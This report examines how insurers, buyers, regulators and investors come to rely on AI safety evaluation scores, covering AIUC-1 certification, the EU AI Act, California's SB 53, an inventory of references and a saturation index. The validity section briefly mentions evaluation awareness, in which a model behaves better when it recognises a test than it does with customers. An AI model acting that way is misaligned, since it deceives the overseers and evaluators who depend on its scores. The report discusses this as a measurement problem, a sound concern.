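# How reliance by insurers, buyers, regulators and investors keeps AI safety evaluations in use after they stop being valid

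## How other institutions come to depend on a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a test whose result people use as evidence about whether an AI system will cause harm. The companies that build large AI models run these tests before a release and publish the scores. Insurers then use the scores to set premiums, hospitals to pick suppliers, regulators to accept models as compliant, and investors to release money, often without running any tests of their own.

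Sharing results in this way saves a great deal of duplicated work, but AI systems change every few months. A test that indicated harm well in January may do so poorly by autumn, while the policies, contracts and regulations that name it stay in force for years. Credit ratings, laboratory emissions tests for cars and LIBOR (a benchmark interest rate) also stayed in rules and contracts after they had become inaccurate.

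### Evaluations, benchmarks and scores

Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The items are usually prompts, meaning written requests to the model, and a second AI model often grades the responses. Organisations increasingly use automated grading to compare models because it handles large volumes and treats different models alike, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Other evaluations need people, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

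*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares a benchmark to an intelligence test. The candidate solves a set of problems and gets a score, which people take as a sign of something broader, such as general ability. The score only measures performance on those problems under that marking scheme.

The share of answers reported as unsafe depends heavily on the scorer, the method used to mark each answer safe or unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts and scorers of five popular safety benchmarks. They ran each set of prompts on 13 open-source models and marked the same answers with all five scorers. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer marked about 97% of the answers as unsafe. The scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe, because it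 requires specific harmful detail, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any reply. If a contract requires "less than 20% unsafe answers" on a set of prompts without naming the scorer, the same answers could meet or fail that requirement depending on which scorer is used.

The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whichever combination the researchers used, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions. Buyers and insurers are more likely to need help comparing models in the middle of the ranking, where the choice of benchmark can decide the order.

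### Behaviour tests and rule-out tests

A system passes a behaviour test by acting safely. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to write a fraudulent email aimed at pensioners, and the chatbot passes that item if it refuses. Its score is the share of such requests it refuses.

A rule-out test checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, so it is reassuring when the model fails. Testers might ask a model to correct mistakes in the laboratory steps for growing a dangerous virus. If it cannot, they have some evidence that it could not yet help an amateur grow one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general method, in which developers set a threshold of ability beyond which severe harm becomes possible, then use proxy tasks to measure how close the model is to it. Since nobody can run these tests constantly, developers add a safety buffer by choosing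 tasks that a model should succeed at some months before it reaches the threshold. The buffer shrinks if models improve faster than the developers assumed.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails the tasks in a rule-out test is probably safe with respect to the danger being tested, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be far from able to help a novice build a weapon. So once models start to succeed at the tasks, the test provides little reassurance. Some developers have already reached this point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, and adds that current tests in general are not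 sufficient to rule out a given capability.

An institution that relies on a score needs to know what kind of test produced it. A 90% failure rate is reassuring on a test of whether a model can help grow viruses, but worrying on a test of whether it refuses to write fraudulent emails.

### Validity, and how a test can lose it quietly

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion that users draw from a score, so it depends on how the test is used. A refusal score may support the claim that one model refuses more of the test's requests than another, but give no support to the claim that an airline can safely let the model issue refunds. A broader claim needs stronger evidence, a principle that Khan and Hadfield-Menell take from earlier research on measurement.

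Predictive validity is the narrower question of how well a score predicts what the system does in real use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as one of several kinds of evidence, along with whether the items cover the whole subject and whether the score agrees with related measures. It is probably the most important kind for an insurer, because claims arise from what a system does after deployment. It is hard to establish because somebody has to compare scores with records of actual harm. CADE's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes that pre-deployment evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour.

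A test can lose both kinds of validity and still produce scores. To run a benchmark, a laboratory needs the prompts, the scorer and a model, and these all still work after the score has stopped meaning what it did. A person who has seen the answers to an intelligence test still gets a high mark. The same can happen in AI when a system's training data contains test items or close variants of them (contamination). A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would with a customer. The top systems may all score near the ceiling (saturation), which researchers can express as an index. Sometimes the product changes while the test stays the same, for instance when a chatbot that only answered questions gains the ability to move money.

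Repeating the test may not reveal any of this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it should measure. An insurer that asks for a second run and gets the same 96% learns that the procedure is stable, but learns nothing about the claims it should expect.

### From the author of a test to the institutions that rely on it

A safety test's author may work at a university, a non-profit, a government institute or a company. The author chooses the items, writes the scoring rule and usually knows best what the test omits. A laboratory, the field's term for a company that develops AI models, then runs the test on its own model and reports the score in a system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. An auditor or certifier may check the laboratory's claim or assess the system against a standard. Finally,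 a relying institution, which may be an insurer, buyer, regulator or investor, makes a decision that depends on the test without running it itself.

Information is lost as a safety evaluation passes from one institution to the next. The evaluation's author saw every item, but the auditor may have seen only a report and the insurer only a certificate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments themselves rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They recommend deeper, secure access for independent auditors.

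Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from, which gives them a particular reason to want test scores. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose partly filling this gap with scores from tests of a specific system. Their schematic premium multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the sector, the risk of many losses at once and the insurer's profit. Performance tests would supply the estimate of probability. Because the formula multiplies its terms, if a system fails twice as often as its score implies, the premium will be half what it should be. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains its own certification standard, AIUC-1, and much of the report describes a market that its authors hope to see built.

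After a loss, a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can already lead to a dispute over whether a cyber insurance policy pays. Trout and colleagues expect AI standards to work the same way.

Buyers use scores to judge qualities that they cannot assess themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that organisations adopting AI use evaluations to judge whether a system can automate particular tasks, while developers and regulators use them to decide whether it is safe to deploy. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) list procurement, insurance, auditing and due diligence (the checks that an investor makes before committing money) among the ways markets can govern AI. If these mechanisms work as they hope, markets would reward careful developers when the measure of risk is reliable, but could reward others when it is not.

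Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and must rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that any weakness in a benchmark also weakens the rules that depend on it.

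Dave and colleagues suggest that investors direct capital towards high scorers, which makes it more valuable for laboratories to train for the benchmark. The idea is part of a framework for a computer simulation, and they do not measure how much weight real investors give to scores. If they are right, though, heavy reliance on a test helps to make it less valid.

### Models change in months and documents in years

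The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many measures of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Individual laboratories release new models about as often. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, at intervals of six to eleven weeks.

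A new leader on a capability index shows how quickly the systems under test are replaced, but it does not by itself invalidate a safety test. The length of task that an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) can complete alone may be a better guide to the size of the change. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for this length at roughly four months, which means an eightfold increase over a one-year insurance policy. Brundage and colleagues think that even an accurate audit may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

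The documents change far more slowly. Insurers commonly renew policies each year, and the traditional questionnaire gives them one snapshot of the customer per year. EU procurement law limits most framework agreements, under which public bodies buy repeatedly from chosen suppliers, to four years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the legislature adopted it in June 2024. Trout and colleagues estimate that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will probably follow a five-year revision cycle. AIUC-1 is an exception, with quarterly revisions and quarterly tests, but this makes it more burdensome for the companies that must meet it, and its requirements keep changing.

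Slow adoption worked well enough for earlier technologies. In late 1996, Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that American insurers founded in 1894, introduced a standard for a device that prevents electrical fires. The national electrical code required the device from 1999. In AI, at the present rate, the top place on Epoch's index would change about twenty times during a three-year wait.

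### When continued use becomes lock-in

In an invented example, a university group publishes version 1.0 of a behaviour test for customer-service agents in January 2026. The test consists of 1,000 harmful requests and a scoring model that counts refusals, with a suggested pass mark of 95%. A developer reports 96% for its agent, and an auditor confirms the figure. Within a few months, four documents name the test.

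| Document | What it requires | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | At least 95% on version 1.0, in return for a lower premium | At renewal, after one year |
| Hospital tender | At least 95% on version 1.0 from every bidder | When the four-year agreement ends |
| Regulation | A pass on version 1.0 as proof of adequate safeguards | After a formal amendment, which takes about three years |
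| Investment agreement | A promise that every new release will pass version 1.0 | When all the parties consent |

All four contain static references, which name one dated version of a test. A dynamic reference would point to whatever version is current.

By December every leading agent scores 98% or 99%. The 1,000 requests have ended up in training data, and the agents can now change customers' account details, which version 1.0 does not test. The university group therefore publishes version 2.0, with new requests and tasks that let the agent take actions. The developer's agent scores 81% on it, but the four documents still specify version 1.0.

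Lock-in is the continued use of a test because leaving it is costly or forbidden, even though a better one is available. To show lock-in, an observer has to establish that the test has become less valid, that a better one exists, and that users stay with the old one. A test's age alone is not evidence of lock-in. If version 1.0 still forecast harm as well as it did in January, the hospital would be right to keep it, and could compare scores from year to year. If it had stopped forecasting harm and nobody had written a replacement, the hospital would have a serious problem, but it could only give the score less weight and look for other evidence.

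In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) describe benchmarks that have outlived their usefulness but persist as de facto standards because of their historical link to an influential model. They observe that laboratories have little incentive to abandon a benchmark on which they look good. They also note that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of leaderboards, which they treat mainly as an obstacle to reform. But that break also makes it harder for an insurer to compare this year's customers with last year's, which is a fair reason to hesitate while the old test still has some validity.

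The hardest thing to establish in the invented case is that version 2.0 is better. It covers more of what the agents now do, but it is new, so nobody has yet compared its scores with a year of claims. The insurer could reasonably ask for both scores at the next renewal before dropping version 1.0. There are no settled rules for resolving the disagreement. NIST's call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

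What it takes to move an institution to version 2.0 also depends on why it still uses version 1.0. An insurer that has not heard of the new version needs only a notice from the test's author. The hospital may accept that version 2.0 is better and still have to judge suppliers by version 1.0 until 2030.

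## Listing who relies on an AI safety evaluation and in what form

An inventory of reliance lists the policies, laws, contracts and tenders that use a safety test's result, with the exact wording of each. A university group needs one before it can replace an old test, and an insurer needs one if it suspects its policies depend on an outdated test.

Searching for a test's name will find only some of the documents that rely on it, because many refer to it indirectly. For example, a hospital's contract may require a certificate, which the certifier awards under a standard that requires the test. Whoever makes the inventory has to follow these links until they reach either a set of test items with a pass mark or a clause that lets someone choose the test.

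Each reference then goes into one of three classes:

- Fixed test: the document names one version of a test and a score, such as "at least 95% on version 1.0".
- Revised standard: the document names a standard that its publisher updates, for example by requiring a valid certificate under it.
- State of the art: the document asks for up-to-date evaluation and leaves the developer or assessor to choose the tests.

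A fixed-test reference goes out of date when the test does. A revised-standard reference stays as current as the publisher keeps the standard, but if the document names a dated edition, it counts as a fixed-test reference. A state-of-the-art reference cannot become tied to an old test, but it is harder to enforce because two developers can choose tests of very different difficulty and both say they complied.

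The main public documents on AI in late 2026 mostly refer to revised standards or the state of the art. Insurers provide the most detailed example.

### AIUC-1, a certificate linked to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025).

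The July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements. Some call for documents, such as a plan for handling a security breach, and others call for technical safeguards, such as limits on the software tools an agent can use. Five require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months, according to the list AIUC supplied with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. These tests cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's intended scope, risks specific to its use, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and unsafe use of tools. A sixth requirement covers adversarial testing, or red teaming, which AIUC's guidance also calls for at least every three months.

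A company that wants the certificate first chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps fix them and then tests the agent in production. An outside auditor reviews the evidence at the end. Sigman (2026), who works for one of the auditors, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that it remains valid only if the agent goes through technical testing at least every three months.

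The tests use more than 5,000 simulated scenarios. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cautions that this figure counts many variants of the same kinds of attack, so it measures breadth more than difficulty. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, adds that the scenarios are useful only if they fit the agent's tools and permissions. For example, a voice agent faces different attacks from an agent that runs code.

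AIUC's quarterly revisions can be substantial. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. A contract that requires "a valid AIUC-1 certificate" would incorporate such changes automatically, while one that requires a certificate under the January 2026 release would stay fixed to that version.

The 51 requirements contain no pass marks. Trout and colleagues report that certification still depends on meeting set benchmarks in standardised performance tests, so the thresholds are in AIUC's testing programme. Of the four AI standards and frameworks they compare, only AIUC-1 has such thresholds. ISO 42001, for instance, requires reliability testing but sets no benchmark for it, and does not mention hallucinations. A buyer who asks for ISO 42001 therefore gets evidence about how a company manages AI, but no score that could go out of date.

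ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers the actions of the company's voice agents when customers use them, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In August 2026 Lovable, whose product writes software from a user's description, became the first coding agent platform to get the certification.

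Accounts differ on whether the insurance comes with the certificate. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that customers of a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London against the failures that the standard targets. Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy once it has the certificate. If an agent fails a retest and its certificate lapses, customers could lose cover that comes with certification, while the effect on cover bought separately depends on the policy's terms.

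It is also unclear what happens to the certificate after a failed retest. In mid-2026 Mindgard found no published grace period or procedure for fixing the failure. AIUC has a page on keeping the certificate, so the terms may have become clearer since, and a buyer who depends on the certificate should ask for them in writing.

### One company as author, tester, certifier and seller of cover

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most consequential issue with the scheme. The closest precedent he finds is credit rating, in which an agency earns its fees from the same companies it grades. This conflict of interest helped to push grades too high in the years before the 2008 crisis. AIUC earns more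 if more companies pass, so it could be tempted to set easy tests.

The founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. But Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and instead earns commission by designing and pricing policies for a licensed carrier, with Beazley named as one partner. The carrier bears the losses, but some of AIUC's commission may depend on keeping them low, so AIUC does have something at stake. The founders' argument would be stronger if AIUC paid claims from its own funds.

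The insurer, on the other hand, has good reason to check the tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance because an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer risks its own capital on its assessment. Applied to AIUC-1, this reasoning suggests that an insurer's willingness to offer high limits at a low price would be better evidence of safety than the certificate alone.

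Outside auditors offer some protection. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC accredited, collects evidence and writes the audit report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, offers a similar service called *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The vendor also decides what counts as the "agent", because AIUC-1 does not define the term, so a certificate may cover a narrower product than the one a hospital is buying.

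None of these conflicts shows that the tests are poor. Finding out would require comparing insurance claims involving certified agents with those involving similar uncertified agents, but the first policies are still very recent.

In its submission, AIUC declares its commercial interest and recommends that certificates inform an institution's judgement without replacing it. It also warns that relying on a few testers or methods could lead to "correlated false confidence". For example, if twenty insurers accepted AIUC-1 and its scenarios missed a common way of stealing customer data, all twenty would underprice the same risk. An inventory can show how many apparently separate decisions depend on one tester.

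### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks in underwriting

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which helps insurers buy their own insurance, published a report on AI evaluation by its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock. He argued that benchmarks were not built for underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a customer and at what price. He told Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions. An insurer wants to know how and how often a model fails, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

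The last point matters because a shared fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average is still ten claims a year, but there are 1,000 in a year when the fault occurs. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases. Trout and colleagues note that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so the second case is plausible.

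Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists Gallagher Re's other objections. High-scoring models can still hallucinate or make inconsistent decisions. Contamination is a growing problem, and training for the same narrow tests may make models more alike. No fixed set of questions can cover the effectively unlimited range of inputs that a customer-facing system can receive.

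The report cites scores of about 95% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on HumanEval as evidence of saturation, but these benchmarks measure scientific knowledge and programming, not safety. Its criticism applies most directly to an insurer that treats a public leaderboard score as a measure of risk. It applies less to repeated tests of one company's agent, such as those under AIUC-1. The report warns about how insurers might use benchmarks but does not establish that any insurer has written one into a policy.

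Gallagher Re would prefer tests that use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks and are repeated as models change. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) lists the measures the firm wants insurers to see, including how often a system hallucinates and how stable its decisions are. Running one broad capabilities index on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cost just under $5,000. A large company could easily afford that every quarter, but it might exceed a small business's insurance premium.

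Restricted access to a model can also make an evaluation hard to repeat. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings, but Pocock argues that insurers need wider independent access and would otherwise have to charge extra for uncertainty. An inventory should therefore note whether anyone other than the original tester can repeat a result.

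### What the proposed insurance stack would add

A month after Gallagher Re's report, Trout and colleagues published their plan for an "AI insurance stack", a set of eight shared functions such as incident databases and standards. They favor testing but largely agree with Pocock about benchmarks, which they consider more useful for sorting applications and spotting trends than for pricing a specific system. Their premium formula would instead use tests of the customer's agent under the conditions in which it will be used.

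A good audit result could substantially lower a company's premium. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. Under the proposal, a company that failed an audit would get time to fix the problem before a second audit. If it failed again, its insurer could raise the premium or decline to renew the policy.

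A certificate could also affect whether the insurer pays a claim. Suppose a policy requires a retailer to keep its AIUC-1 certificate valid, but the retailer misses a quarterly test in March and the certificate lapses. In April its AI agent sends refunds to the wrong accounts. The insurer could refuse the claim because the retailer broke a condition of the policy, even if the agent would have passed the missed test or the test didn't cover refunds.

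Trout and colleagues offer this as an advantage of standards for insurers, by analogy with security certificates in cyber insurance. They do not present it as existing practice in AI policies. If insurers adopt such clauses, companies would need to keep passing the named test whether or not it was still a good measure of their risk.

The paper also describes a related danger in legislation. A law could protect companies from liability if they hold a recognised certificate. If the standard behind the certificate was premature or slow to change, the law would preserve the standard's weaknesses. One alternative the paper discusses is for governments to license private verifiers and revoke the licence of any that do poor work.

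For now, most insurance against AI failures involves no AI test. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies whose general terms cover AI without mentioning it. Some insurers are excluding generative AI from their general liability policies, using standard wording that took effect in the US in January 2026. The market for policies that explicitly cover AI, including the AIUC-1-backed ones, is small, with limits of up to $50 million.

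### Regulators ask for the state of the art

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is one of two provisions in the Act that people often cite as references to benchmarks. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The article does not specify a particular test or a required score.

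The two requirements in that wording may conflict. A provider that follows an agreed protocol could meet the requirement for standardisation but not the one for the state of the art, if researchers have since discredited the protocol.

Article 15(2) concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It tells the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for qualities such as accuracy and robustness. The duty falls on the Commission, so the provision does not oblige a provider to pass anything. A fixed test could still enter through the product's own documents, because Article 15(3) makes providers state their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. (Article 51(3) separately lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks by which it classifies general-purpose models.)

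The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under Article 55. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and lists possible methods, including benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Under the Code, evaluations should be valid and reproducible. Signatories set their own risk thresholds, and for their most capable models they generally have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. An inventory entry for the Code would therefore have no version or pass mark of its own, and somebody would have to read each company's report to find them.

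California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Like the EU's rules, it leaves the choice of test to the developer.

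SB 53 penalises large developers by up to $1 million per violation for not following their own frameworks. This can make a developer's voluntary choice of test enforceable. Suppose a developer promises extra security for any model that scores above 60% on a particular virology test. If its next model scores 65% and it releases the model without the extra security, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though the test does not appear in the statute.

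The developer can change such a promise fairly easily, but it has to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could replace an outdated test this way, or replace a demanding test with an easier one. The published reasons are the main protection against a switch to easier tests.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It too relies on the developers' own frameworks rather than a test the state has chosen.

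### Buyers ask for testing or certificates

US federal agencies follow memoranda on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget. M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, with tests that reflect the outcomes they expect in practice. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may send the model questions and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. In December 2025, M-26-04 added contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for large language models. None of these memoranda requires a minimum score on a named benchmark.

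An agency counts as a relying institution here if it lacks the staff or access to test a system itself and accepts the vendor's scores, but not if it does its own testing.

British procurement rules are no more specific. The Procurement Act 2023 steers public bodies towards describing the performance they need, where they can, instead of a particular design. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, suggests questions about bidders' use of AI in writing their tenders and delivering the service. Neither document names a safety evaluation. A hospital or ministry could still name one in a tender, so a public-sector inventory would need to include individual tenders as well as national rules.

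Private buyers seem more interested in certificates. In August 2026, Lovable aimed three announcements at corporate purchasing teams, including one about its AIUC-1 certificate. Sigman says that large buyers increasingly include AI governance in their vendor assessments, although auditors have an interest in encouraging this. Mindgard warns that a failed quarterly test becomes a business risk if the vendor has promised a customer that it will remain certified. Such a promise would be a revised-standard reference with a clear consequence, but the terms of these contracts are rarely public.

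Buyers can look up some certificates. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes a certified product that coaches sales staff. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools, data and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC similarly advises banks that a provider's certificate or system card can inform their checks but cannot show that they have configured the product safely for their own use.

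### Investors have the least documented reliance

Investors can use published ratings to compare AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The 2025 index combined information about company policies with results on fixed benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety. A fund could exclude companies with low grades, or use the ratings from a single benchmark such as AILuminate, without looking at the underlying tests.

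An index of this kind makes it harder to see which tests its users rely on. If HELM Safety stopped separating safe models from unsafe ones, the index would still give every company a letter grade, but part of that grade would no longer be informative. An investor who wanted to list the tests behind a decision would need the index's methods as well as its grades.

Investment agreements are usually private, so a promise to pass a named test might never become public. Prospectuses are public, and in the US investors can sue over materially false statements in them, which gives a company reason to describe its evaluations carefully. But US securities law does not require an AI company to run any particular safety test, and a description of a test in a prospectus is weaker evidence of reliance than a clause that makes funding depend on the result.

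### The inventory in late 2026

| Who relies | Document or arrangement | What it asks for | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | AIUC-1-backed policies | A certificate, with technical tests at least every three months | Revised standard | In use |
| Insurers | Trout and colleagues' proposal | Regular tests of the customer's system with the latest methods | State of the art | Proposed |
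| Regulators | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Standardised, up-to-date evaluation and adversarial testing | State of the art | Law |
| Regulators | EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art evaluations against the signatory's own thresholds | State of the art | Voluntary |
| Regulators | California's SB 53 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | State of the art, unless the framework names a fixed test | Law |
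| Regulators | New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | State of the art, with the same exception | From January 2027 |
| Buyers | US federal memoranda | Tests before use that reflect real conditions | State of the art | Issued in 2025 |
| Buyers | Private purchasing checks | Evidence of AI governance, such as an AIUC-1 certificate | Revised standard | Reported by an auditor and vendors |
| Investors | AI Safety Index | Scores on several benchmarks, among other indicators | Fixed tests | Published, with unknown effect on investment |

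No law, insurance arrangement or purchasing rule in the table makes a decision depend on a specific score on one dated version of a benchmark. The only row with fixed tests is an index, and its influence on investors is unknown. Reliance on revised standards does occur, but the documented cases in insurance involve a handful of companies. Refusing claims over a lapsed AI certificate is a proposal based on an analogy with cyber insurance, and Gallagher Re's concern about pricing from benchmarks is a warning, so neither is a documented case.

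Reliance on fixed tests may be more common than public documents suggest. People are most likely to specify a particular test and score in private contracts, individual tenders and company frameworks, because they need a requirement that both sides can check. A clause that requires state-of-the-art evaluation can also become a fixed test in practice if developers and regulators get used to the same benchmark and nobody wants to be the first to drop it.

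### What each entry should record

Each entry needs at least five fields: the version of the test or standard, the threshold, the consequence of failing, the renewal date and who can amend the reference. The table below gives these for the invented hospital tender from the previous section and for an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

| Field | Hospital tender (invented) | AIUC-1-backed policy |
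|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, from January 2026 | The latest release, unless the policy names a date |
| Threshold | 95% of harmful requests refused | Pass marks in AIUC's technical tests |
| Consequence of failing | The bidder cannot win the contract | The certificate is at risk, and the policy wording decides what happens to cover |
| Renewal date | 2030 | 12 months for the certificate, with tests at least every three |
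| Who can amend it | The hospital, when the agreement ends | AIUC for the standard, and the insurer and customer for the policy |

The last field often needs two answers, because different organisations control the test and the document that mentions it. AIUC can improve its scenarios without asking the insurer. The university group in the invented example can publish version 2.0 at any time, but only the hospital can put it into the tender.

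Two more fields are worth adding for AI: the exact configuration the assessor examined, and whether the system is currently approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC recommends that assurance records state both. A new model version, a new tool or permission to make larger payments could each be a reason to test again. For example, if an airline gives its certified chatbot the power to issue refunds in June, the entry should show that the chatbot was last tested in April, before it could move any money.

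## Checking whether scores still tell systems apart

Scores can help an institution choose between systems only if the systems score differently. When a test is saturated, the top systems all score near the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Saturation is easier to detect than other losses of validity because anyone can check for it using the published scores and the number of test items.

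The check has to allow for chance. If one agent refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and another refuses 975, a different 1,000 requests of the same kind might reverse their order. A measure of saturation therefore compares the gap between the top systems' scores with the gap that chance alone could produce.

### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index that makes this comparison. It needs the best score on the leaderboard (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of test items (n). The first step estimates the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores, called its standard error:

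SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / nᵃ]

The terms on top measure how much pass-or-fail results vary from item to item. They are smaller when nearly every item is a pass. Dividing by the number of items makes scores from longer tests more certain. The exponent a, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much a test's length reduces the uncertainty. The standard statistical formula uses a = 1. Akhtar and colleagues use a = 0.5 by default, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32.

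The second step expresses the gap as a number of standard errors, and the third converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the top five systems have identical scores, and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. The paper calls saturation very low when S is under 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that. Saturation counts as high only if the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

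### How the choice of a can decide the result

Suppose that in September, on version 1.0 of the invented behaviour test described earlier, the best agent refuses 98% of the 1,000 harmful requests and the fifth-best refuses 96%.

| Value of a | Items the formula counts | SE (percentage points) | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.80 | High |
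| 1 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 2.63 | 0.001 | Very low |

Suppose a regulation says that version 1.0 lapses once S reaches 0.7, but doesn't give a value for a. A developer that wants to keep the old test can use the standard formula and report an S of 0.001, while a rival that wants the new one can use the paper's default and report 0.80. Both calculations are correct, so a rule that uses the index to retire a test has to specify a before anyone knows the scores.

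It also has to specify how many top systems to compare. If the third-best agent scored 97.5%, comparing the top three instead of the top five would raise S from 0.80 to 0.98.

Akhtar and colleagues tested both choices on their own set of 60 benchmarks:

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 and top 5 systems | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| a = 0.5 and a = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
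| a = 0.5 and a = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

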